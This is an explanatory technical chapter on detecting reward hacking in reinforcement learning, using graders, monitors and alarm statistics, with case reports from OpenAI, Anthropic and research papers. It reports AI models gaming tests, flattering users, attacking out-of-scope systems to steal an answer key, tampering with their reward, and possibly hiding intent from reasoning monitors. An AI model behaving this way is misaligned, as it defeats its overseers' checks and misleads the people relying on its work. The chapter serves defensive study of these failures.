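Training a model on the judge's ratings changes the judge's bias. Suppose that after such training, the judge's pass rate rises to 97% while the physicians' falls to 84%. Subtracting the old bias of 5 points from the judge's rate would give 92%, an apparent improvement of 5 points, although the true rate has dropped by about 3. The judge is now 13 points too lenient, and the developers would discover this only by having physicians label answers from the new checkpoint.

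## Experiments in detecting a breakdown during training

Physicians can detect that an LLM judge has become too lenient, but they cannot grade a new sample after every update. Developers therefore monitor more easily collected signals while the model trains, and ask physicians to grade a sample when one of the signals changes.

### What reward and KL divergence leave out

The dashboard for a reinforcement learning run usually plots the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy. Both can look the same whether the model is getting better or worse. Suppose that before training, the medical assistant evades a question half the time, answers it correctly a quarter of the time, and answers with a dosing error a quarter of the time. The reward model scores evasions 0 and both other answers 1. If training cuts evasions to 10%, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the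 KL divergence reaches 0.46 nats, whether the lost evasions are replaced entirely by correct answers or entirely by the dosing error.

A sudden jump in reward deserves investigation, but many failures don't produce one. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) plotted reward against true performance for three known failures. With sycophancy, the two rose together for much of the run before separating. With a reward model that favored long answers, performance peaked early and then declined while the reward kept rising. The break was abrupt only in coding. Once the model found a way to exploit the tests, its reward accelerated and its performance fell below its starting level.

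Software errors can also go unnoticed. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes a one-line mistake that made the updates wrong while the loss fell as expected. The mistake was in TRL, a widely used open-source training library, and a contributor found it by comparing the code with the method's published specification, not by looking at a training curve.

Developers can add four signals to the dashboard: the gap between the training grader's scores and a held-out grader's; the share of rollouts that a monitor flags; drift in length, style or refusals; and the reward model's internal representations.

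### A second grader

If the training grader's scores rise and a held-out grader's do not, the policy may be exploiting the training grader. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test of this idea on about 750 programming problems, with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own verifier (the program that checks solutions) with a deliberate weakness, and a secure verifier checks the same solutions. The test uses the difference between the two rewards to measure reward hacking.

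In the run that EleutherAI shows, the gap between the weak and secure verifiers' pass rates grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the programs that only the weak verifiers passed were not hacks of the intended kind but honest attempts with bugs, which got through because the weak verifiers tested too few cases. Developers should therefore compare the gap with its value at the start of training. If the weak verifier passes 52% of solutions at first and the secure one passes 40%, the 12-point gap may consist entirely of honest mistakes. If the pass rates later reach 70% and 55%, the gap has grown by only 3 points, and someone has to read the additional programs to find out whether they are exploits.

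*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked held-out tests and an LLM judge against human review in an environment where coding agents could easily cheat. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests improved detection very little, probably because a failed test shows only that a program is wrong, while a judge that reads the program can often tell whether it was an honest attempt. Held-out tests are still useful for measuring how many solutions are correct, which a judge of cheating does not do.

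EleutherAI also found large differences between model families. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of 13 new kinds when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. A gap that stayed flat while training one model is therefore weak evidence that the same environment is safe for another.

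### Drift in length, style and refusals

A program can count words, farewells, headings or refusals in every rollout with very little compute. When Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO against the reward model that favored length, the average response grew from 142 to 341 tokens. ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, ended at 24.1, slightly above its starting value of 22.8, so a team tracking only ROUGE would have missed the growth in length.

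Developers can calculate how much of a rise in reward comes from longer answers. Suppose that at first 80% of the assistant's answers are short, with an average reward of 1.0, and 20% are long, with an average of 2.0. The overall average is 1.2. Later, only 30% are short, the two averages have risen to 1.1 and 2.1, and the overall average is 1.8. If the mix of lengths had stayed the same, the reward would have risen by only 0.1. The other 0.5 comes from writing more long answers. Longer answers are not necessarily worse, so physicians could then grade a few dozen short and long answers to the same questions to see whether the extra length helps patients.

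Training prompts often change during a run, and harder prompts may call for longer answers or more refusals. Developers can avoid mistaking the effect of new prompts for a change in the model by testing every checkpoint on the same prompts. For refusals, these prompts need to include both harmful and acceptable requests.

### Reading the reward model's internal representations

A reward model converts a response into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, which its last layer reduces to one score. Two responses with equal scores can have very different representations. Beigi and colleagues used these differences to train a classifier, the Auditor, to recognize responses whose high scores are undeserved.

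They needed examples of such responses, so they trained another language model to find weaknesses in the reward model. Not all of its high-scoring responses were bad, and they filtered them with

*S* = (1 − *C*) · *G*

*G* is the amount by which the response outscores the answer that people preferred, divided by the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. *C* measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the response matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, in representation space. If the rejected answer scores 0, the preferred one 1 and the new response 1.5, *G* is 0.5. If *C* is 0.9, *S* is only 0.05, and the response may simply be better. If *C* is 0.2, *S* is 0.4, and the response is more suspicious.

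They then tested the Auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with rewards above 0.85.

| Detector | Average score, genuine | Average score, exploitative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The reward model shows only a small difference because the responses were chosen for their high scores. The comparison between GPT-4 and the Auditor is more informative, but the genuine responses came from the preference data and the exploitative ones from a model trained to exploit, so the Auditor may partly have detected the source of the responses. A stricter test would use genuine and exploitative responses from the same checkpoint.

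The reported error rates also depend on which responses the Auditor evaluates. For coding, the Auditor wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine responses and missed 5.2% of exploits. Elsewhere the paper gives an AUC of 0.84 for coding. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine response, so 0.5 is chance. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.89, so they cannot come from the same set of responses as the reported 0.84. A developer should measure the error rates again on rollouts from the actual run.

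An Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training task or the test task was coding. A detector trained on flattery might therefore detect padding in the medical assistant's answers but miss a new way to pass the dose check.

In *IR3*, the same group (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) designed a method for examining a model after training. It compares responses from before and after training, estimates what reward would explain the change, and splits that reward into features. The method flags a feature that adds more to the reward on known hacked examples than it usually does, by over two standard deviations. For example, a feature that usually adds 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would be flagged if it added 0.8 on those examples, which is three standard deviations above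 normal. In three experiments the method detected hacked outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for thresholds on the proxy score. Because it requires some known hacked examples, it is better suited to finding the cause of a discovered failure than to discovering one.

### How many flags should raise an alarm

If 1% of rollouts show an unwanted behavior, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of containing at least one case. If the behavior occurs in one rollout in 1,000, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that whoever reads the sample recognizes every case.

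Monitors can miss real cases and flag clean ones. A monitor with a 5% false positive rate flags about 15 of the 297 clean rollouts in the sample of 300, along with the 3 real cases if it catches them all, so only about one flag in six is real. A team that stopped training whenever a rollout was flagged would stop every run, including those in which the behavior never occurred.

To interpret the number of flags, developers need a baseline, which they can measure by running the monitor on the model as it was before training. With a baseline of 5%, a sample of 300 rollouts produces 15 flags on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The 18 flags in the example are less than one standard deviation above that average, so 300 rollouts are enough to contain the behavior but too few to show that it has increased. The table gives the approximate number of rollouts needed for an 80% chance of exceeding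 the baseline by three standard deviations, assuming that the monitor catches every real case and the baseline is known exactly.

| Actual rate of the behavior | 5% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,100 rollouts | 1,800 rollouts |
| 2% | 2,100 rollouts | 500 rollouts |
| 5% | 360 rollouts | 100 rollouts |

The threshold has to be high because the monitor checks so often. In a run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts each, an alarm set two standard deviations above the baseline would go off about 14 times even if nothing had changed. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off about once. Pooling the flags from 30 steps makes slow increases easier to detect but delays the alarm.

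Flags can also rise because the monitor starts to flag more clean answers, which may happen if answers grow longer or more technical. Reading a sample of the flagged rollouts can show whether this has happened, and reading some unflagged ones shows how much the monitor could be missing. Suppose the monitor flags 600 of 10,000 rollouts. Reviewers read 100 of these and find 17 real cases, which suggests about 100 among the 600. They also read 300 unflagged rollouts and find none. As many as 1% of the 9,400 unflagged rollouts, or 94, could still contain the behavior, so the true number may be nearly twice the estimate from the flagged rollouts alone.

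### Choosing a monitor before the run

Developers usually choose a monitor by measuring its accuracy on examples collected in advance. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that this accuracy was a poor guide to how well a monitor worked during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments whose rewards had known flaws, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds. The model could exploit these flaws by passing coding problems without solving them, agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, or adding invented facts to a biography. The researchers penalized or discarded responses that the monitor flagged to try to prevent this.

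The medical environment resembles the running example. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. Half of the patients' suggestions were incorrect. Although correct answers earned more, the model learned to agree with patients.

In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues compared realistic monitors with artificial ones. The realistic monitors were an LLM judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal representations. The artificial monitors used the true labels with some flipped at random, which made them 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. At 70% and 90%, they reduced hacking and preserved performance at least as well as realistic monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Unlike a monitor with random errors, a realistic monitor tends to make the same mistake on similar responses.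 Rewarding a model for satisfying its monitor can also weaken the monitor.

Nobody can deploy the artificial monitors, because they require the true labels. But developers can look for patterns in a real monitor's mistakes. A monitor that misses 10% of cases, spread evenly across topics, lengths and styles, is safer than one whose misses all come from one kind of answer.

The comparison also shows how accurate a penalty has to be. In this environment a solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and a flag cost 3 points. With a 90% accurate monitor, an exploit earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. With these rewards, honesty pays better whenever

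detection rate − false positive rate > 1 − success rate of honest attempts

A monitor that is equally accurate on honest and hacked responses must be right more than 82.5% of the time at a 35% success rate, and more than 75% of the time at a 50% success rate. This calculation describes average incentives and assumes fixed error rates, but the realistic monitors' error rates changed. In the biography environment, for example, the probe caught 68% of cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run. At that detection rate, a 95% chance of flagging at least one case of a behavior that occurs in 1% of rollouts requires sampling about 1,000 rollouts, compared with 300 if the probe caught every case.

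Stronger judges lost less of their accuracy during training. Four LLM judges did about equally well on examples collected before training, but models trained with the most capable judge, GLM 5.1, ended up solving 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helped one of two judges and harmed the other.

Keeping a judge out of training only partly protected its accuracy. In three runs that used Qwen3 235B as the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The intervals are wide, from 12% to 48% for GLM 5.1. But if all four judges started out about equally accurate, comparing the monitor with one of the other judges would have revealed less than a third of the monitor's decline.

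Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to the other two environments. They lowered the threshold for a flag, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. They discarded rollouts flagged by probes instead of penalizing them. In the medical environment, the revised monitors cut the rate of unwarranted agreement by 22 to 23 points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. For biographies, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points and the improved probe by only 9. These results come from one small model and from flaws the researchers already knew about, so they are more useful for comparing monitors than for estimating how often a monitor will find an unfamiliar exploit.

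### Predicting when hacking will take over

Some developers may prefer to identify a risky run before they pay for it. Counting how often the model already hacks may not be enough. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that a model with a higher initial rate of hacking could take longer to reach onset, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. They recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, covering 33 training recipes and over 19 million rollouts.

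The simulator replaces the language model with three probabilities for each training prompt: those of a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. At each step, it samples rollouts from these probabilities, finds which ones earned more than the average for their prompt, and adjusts the probabilities for all prompts. The strengths of these adjustments, including how much a rewarded hack on one prompt raises hacking on others, come from real training runs.

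Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset for eight new recipes on a model with 4 billion. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five actual runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, because the onset varies so much between runs that the median of five is noisy. The predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order, compared with 0.67 for the order estimated from five runs. With eight recipes, the 95% interval for the 0.85 correlation is about 0.36 to 0.97.

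The simulator needs reference runs in the same environment with the same pool of prompts, and a detector that already recognizes the hack, so it can't warn about an exploit nobody has seen. An onset of 50% is also far too late for an alarm, though a team could use the predicted date to decide when to sample more heavily.

The experiments also suggest why some training recipes fail sooner. GRPO, the algorithm in both studies, compares each rollout with others for the same prompt. If one of 16 rollouts earns full reward by hacking and the other 15 fail, the hack receives an advantage of 3.75. If eight of the other 15 solve the problem honestly, the hack's advantage is only 0.85, and training reinforces the eight correct solutions as well. Hacks therefore tend to gain a larger advantage on hard problems, where fewer rollouts succeed honestly. Drawing more rollouts per prompt also makes a rare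 hack easier to discover. A hack that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 and 6.2% of groups of 64, and Deng and colleagues found that larger groups could bring the onset forward.

Wong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. All their unmonitored runs on hard problems ended up hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set, where hacking also started about 70 steps later. But Deng and colleagues found that hacking started earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. The two findings are compatible because Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones, while an easy-first order keeps the hard problems and puts them late in the run.

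Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orders for the prompts and then trained real models on them. On average, the onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, and the share of correct solutions before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. This is a substantial gain, since it nearly doubles the usable length of a run, but it does not fix the flaw that causes the failure.

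### When a broad audit shows little

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic tested what happens when many such flaws remain. They trained a model the size of the company's large Opus models on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack, and the behavior spread beyond the training tasks. In simulated security exercises, it attacked systems outside the permitted scope to steal an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorized attack.

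Ordinary behavioral evaluations showed little sign of this. The model seemed well behaved in scenarios that had no clear grader and where no bad behavior would earn a high score. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

An average over many scenarios can hide a failure of this kind. If 5 of 100 audit scenarios contain a visible grader, and misconduct in those five rises from zero to 60%, the overall rate rises by only 3 percentage points. A developer who reports the five separately will see the whole increase. For the medical assistant, the developer would compare conversations in which the answer will obviously be scored with otherwise identical ones in which it won't.

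The model's written reasoning was more revealing than its ordinary behavior. During the harmful actions, the reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or reach a high score. This is an argument for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or an LLM judge reads the reasoning that a model writes before its answer or action. Wong and colleagues trained their models without such reasoning, so their results do not show how well this monitoring works.

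Developers can evaluate a chain-of-thought monitor by running two judges on the same transcripts with known hacks. One judge receives the reasoning and the actions, and the other receives only the actions. Their thresholds should give both the same false positive rate, because otherwise the first judge might detect more hacks only by flagging more of everything. If the first judge detects 80 of 100 hacks at a 1% false positive rate and the second detects 60, the reasoning adds 20 detections. The test also has to cover later checkpoints, since reasoning that is informative early in training may stop being informative, especially if a grader has scored it by accident.

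Tasks with no legitimate solution avoid much of the false-positive problem. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests, including a misconfigured security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. A model that "solves" such an exercise has almost certainly broken a rule. If a model cheats on 1% of 300 impossible tasks, the three successes stand out because a model that follows the rules would have almost none, whereas three real cases among 18 flags are hard to distinguish from the false positives. EleutherAI proposes using easily hackable problems, which it calls canaries, in a similar way, but reports no results for them yet.

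### Responding to an alarm

When an alarm goes off, the team should pause training and read the flagged rollouts to check whether the behavior is real, since further training could reinforce it. If the rise in flags comes from the monitor's false positives, the team can resume from the same checkpoint with a new baseline.

If the behavior is real, the team should return to an earlier checkpoint, and the last one without an alarm is probably too recent. Suppose the alarm goes off when 5% of rollouts contain the hack, and the rate has been doubling every 20 steps. About 113 steps earlier, the rate would have been about 0.1%, and a sample of 300 rollouts would usually have contained no hacks. Developers can test older checkpoints with a larger sample, concentrating on the prompts where the hack later appeared.

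Restarting alone rarely solves the problem, because the same reward will favor the same behavior. All ten of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on hard problems hacked, although each saw the data in a different order. The team therefore has to repair the environment, for example by closing the loophole in the tests, or remove the prompts that depend on it. SimHack can help the team decide which prompts to inspect first, because it estimates how strongly a hack on each one spreads to the others. Frequency alone would be a misleading guide. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were at first much rarer than other faulty programs that passed the visible tests, but they came to dominate the run.

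When the flaw is in a reward model, developers can add the hacked responses to its training data as rejected examples and retrain it. Beigi and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with the exploits their adversarial model found. After reinforcement learning with the retrained reward model, the sycophancy rate was 43.1%, compared with 67.6% with the original, and the rate of cheating on code was 32.3%, compared with 56.9%. Before reinforcement learning, the rates were 34.1% and 3.8%, so retraining removed most of the added sycophancy but less than half of the added cheating.

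A retrained reward model may also score on a different scale, and its errors will differ from the old model's. Before resuming the run, the medical assistant's developers would have to measure new baselines for the reward and for the gap between it and the held-out grader's score. They would also have to get physicians to grade fresh answers from the checkpoint they returned to.

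## What developers have reported from training runs and released models

In most of the experiments above, researchers had planted a flaw or already knew where to look for one. Developers have also reported unplanned failures in their own models, both in large training runs and in products that hundreds of millions of people use.

These accounts resemble case reports in medicine, which describe what happened to one patient. They can show that a failure is possible and suggest how it came about, but they can't show how common it is, because companies write only about problems they noticed and chose to disclose. They also have no comparison group. If a company changes three things after a failure and the failure doesn't return, nobody knows which change helped, or whether the failure would have returned without them.

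### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's review.

OpenAI usually tests training changes separately, then combines the successful ones in a single model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

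An invented example shows how several harmless-looking changes can do this. Suppose the combined reward is 0.25 points higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.1. The reference policy gives the two answers equally often, and the KL penalty β is 0.1. The table shows how often the policy that maximizes the objective would give the flattering answer.

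| Changes included | Lead of the frank answer | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 8% |
| One | 0.15 | 18% |
| Two | 0.05 | 38% |
| All three | −0.05 | 62% |

A team that tested each change separately would never see a model that flatters more often than not. It can find such interactions by retraining the combined model with one change removed each time, which takes three extra runs in this case. It also needs a test that measures flattery, which OpenAI's release process lacked.

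The offline tests, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because thumbs ratings had also helped train the model, the A/B test was a poor check on the reward based on them. If users favor agreement, as some of the studies of human raters found, a more agreeable model scores higher on both the reward and the test. A short test also can't show how a user's relationship with an agreeable assistant develops. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

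The remaining evidence came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each model before launch. Some said the behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these vague doubts and positive metrics, and it launched the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

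By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' judgments even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to offer interested users an optional early test phase and to publish notes on known limitations with each update.

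The new rules don't specify how much doubt should stop a release, and the case isn't enough to work it out, because OpenAI did not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose ten testers judge each version independently, and each has a 10% chance of feeling uneasy about a good one. At least one of them will object to 65% of good versions, so a single objection can't be enough to stop a release. If the company requires three objections, it holds back only 7% of good versions and, if each tester has a 40% chance of noticing the problem in a bad version, catches 83% of bad ones. A company could estimate these rates by recording every tester's verdict before launch and comparing it with what happened afterward.

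OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, though such tests are most likely to catch the kinds of flattery their designers already know about.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was harmless, and one "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming. No existing test measured this failure, and no evaluation score collapsed or training metric jumped.

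After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI searched the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. The creatures appeared even more often with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the cause in four steps.

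1. OpenAI divided the answers by the personality that users had selected. One option, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".
2. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, it compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets.
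3. It tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy system prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions.
4. It searched the data for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the words.

The numbers in the first step imply that a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response elsewhere. This makes the Nerdy personality worth investigating, but its prompt asks for playful language, so the difference doesn't show that training was responsible. The second step provides evidence that it was. OpenAI compared answers to the same task, which removed differences in subject matter. If the reward didn't depend on these words, answers containing them would score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21,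 and if the datasets were independent, a result of at least 16 out of 21 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favored the word or the playful style around it. To find out, a developer could use the same approach as the padding test for answer length, replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and scoring them again.

The third step explains why users without the Nerdy personality also saw goblins. Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but a model uses the same weights for every personality. If the share of answers with a goblin rises from 1% to 4% under the Nerdy prompt, it might rise from 0.02% to 0.08% elsewhere. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some rewarded outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit in every condition.

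OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress them. Removing a flawed reward doesn't remove its effects from text that earlier models wrote, so developers who reuse that text have to search it for those effects too. If the medical assistant learned soothing phrases from a reward for calming anxious patients, those phrases might later appear in its answers to physicians.

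Searching only for words that somebody has already noticed can miss others. OpenAI later found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A program can compare how often two models use each word, but it will produce false alarms. Among 50,000 words, about 70 would rise by more than three standard deviations by chance, so reviewers should start with the words whose use has multiplied.

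### Repairing training environments

Like the Nerdy reward, programs that check solutions automatically can favor things their designers didn't intend, and developers who audit their training runs find many such flaws. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The researchers audited the 147 training environments before and throughout the run. They made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, including repositories for widely available public environments.

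Every one to three days, the developers extracted records from between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They searched these for impossible events, such as a session with two final results, and for sessions lost to technical errors. They also looked for suspicious commands, such as an attempt to read the grader's files, and for large groups of sessions with identical scores. In each environment, they reconstructed the three best solutions to see what those solutions actually did. They confirmed each problem in the raw logs before changing anything.

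The most common flaw, found in sixty environments, was revealing some form of the reference solution, usually through feedback to the agent. In other cases, the agents found a way to score well without doing the intended work.

| Task | Shortcut | Score from the shortcut | Best honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a C compiler | Store the right outputs in a table | 1,247 | 289 |
| Write a graphics driver | Reject every shader program | About 0.6 | 0.37 |
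| Write a WebAssembly interpreter | Print "error" every time | 28.74 | About 38 |

The last two shortcuts work because one answer is correct in most of the test cases. In the interpreter environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly 28.74 points, so a cluster of identical scores is a useful warning of such shortcuts.

Zarov and colleagues corrected several of these scores for chance, using measures such as Youden's *J*, which is the share of valid cases a program accepts plus the share of invalid cases it rejects, minus 1. Suppose the medical assistant's dose check contains 90 safe doses and 10 dangerous ones. A model that calls every dose safe is right 90% of the time, but its *J* is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A model that flips a coin also averages 0. Multiplying the two shares instead would give the coin-flipping model 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the full score. One of the cryptography environments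 had this flaw, and in a simulation a coin-flipping program scored about 12,200 there, eight times as much as a partial but honest implementation.

The agents often turned to another shortcut when one was closed. Zarov and colleagues removed later code changes from the version history of a set of programming tasks because those changes included the solution. In one audit after that fix, agents instead downloaded the solution from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

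To defend against stored outputs, the compiler environment also changed variable names and spacing in the test programs before grading. One agent built a table that ignored both and matched all 518 altered programs. When the researchers made deeper changes, such as rewriting constants, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs. They concluded that only newly generated programs solve the problem completely.

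The audit shows that trained agents find flaws that code review misses. It doesn't show how much the repairs improved the model, because nobody trained a second model on the unrepaired environments. Not every fix corresponds to a case of reward hacking, since some tasks were simply broken.

Another option is to remove cheating from the training data. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a coding model from IQuest Research, describes using automatic rules and an LLM judge to audit the collected attempts. The company excludes confirmed cheating from training and uses it to write new blocking rules. Like a training monitor, this process removes the reward only for the shortcuts it detects. IQuest Research also requires that each coding task accept its reference solution and reject an attempt that does nothing. The medical assistant's developers could likewise test that every automatic check passes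 a physician's answer and fails an empty one.

### Graders that saw the model's reasoning

A training system can also contain a mistake that does not show up in any rollout. In some reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI accidentally let the LLM judges that helped set the reward read the model's reasoning. It discovered the mistake when it built a system to detect such cases and scanned earlier runs. The mistake matters because a model that gets less reward for admitting a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning, which would make chain-of-thought monitoring less useful.

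OpenAI investigated the consequences and showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an outside group. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes two main pieces of evidence. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the judges' scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals the model's behavior stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure.

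Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small. The lead reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake had caused. The evidence rules out a large effect on the judges, but a small one could still matter over a long training run. Two judges with slightly different instructions might disagree in 3% of cases, so comparing judges can't easily detect a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

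For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge scored 1.5% of the training attempts. In the review's hypothetical example, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and the judge lowers the reward only then. That would be 15 in every million training attempts (the review gives 150 because of an arithmetic slip). The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire without losing it, and the overall measure of its reasoning would hardly change. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that training had suppressed signs of this kind.

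OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had, and various properties of the reasoning did not change. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. However, rare admissions of bad intent might respond to training at a different speed.

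The reviewers considered OpenAI's conclusion reasonable if the information that the company withheld supports its case. But they said the case would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people. The missing information included the total amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. Without that figure, outsiders can't compare the experiments with the real run.

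Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticized the company for this, but noted that Anthropic's risk report relied little on the model's reasoning. It also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI's later scan showed that this had not always been true, so a direct check is necessary even when a developer has good intentions and appears to outsiders to have avoided the mistake.

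To check whether graders can see a model's reasoning, developers can simply insert a distinctive string into the reasoning of a few test rollouts and search for it in everything the graders receive. This won't reveal indirect influences on the reasoning. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on a flaw in the older models' reasoning. It also notes that rewards for final answers can change the reasoning. Either effect might matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

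### Replaying real conversations

Before release, developers can compare old and new models on the same real conversations. They take a sample of conversations that users have agreed to share, remove identifying details and delete the last answer. The candidate model writes its own answer from the same point, and an LLM judge or a physician grades both answers without being told which model wrote which. Neither the GPT-4o tests nor the early search for verbal tics used a broad comparison of this kind.

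Using the same conversations for both models makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a judge flags unwarranted agreement in 40 of 2,000 answers from the old model and 60 from the new one, and 20 conversations are flagged for both models. That leaves 20 conversations flagged only for the old model and 40 only for the new one. The difference of 20 has a standard error of √(20 + 40), or 7.7, so it is 2.6 standard errors from zero. If each model had answered a separate sample of 2,000 conversations, the same rates would differ by only 2.0 standard errors.

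Real conversations also contain situations that a test designer might not think of, such as a patient who returns to a mistaken belief after ten messages about something else, and they may make it harder for the model to recognize a test. But replay measures only the next answer. With a more agreeable model, the user might have written different messages from the start, and the two might have encouraged each other more with each turn. Replay can miss this effect because the conversation still contains the old model's answers. For an assistant that uses tools, developers would also have to simulate the tools, because repeating a real action could send an email or change a medical record twice.

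Replay still needs a grader for the behavior being tested. The GPT-4o candidate could have passed this test too if no grader checked for flattery. The developers should therefore also have people read a sample of paired answers without a checklist and describe any consistent difference.
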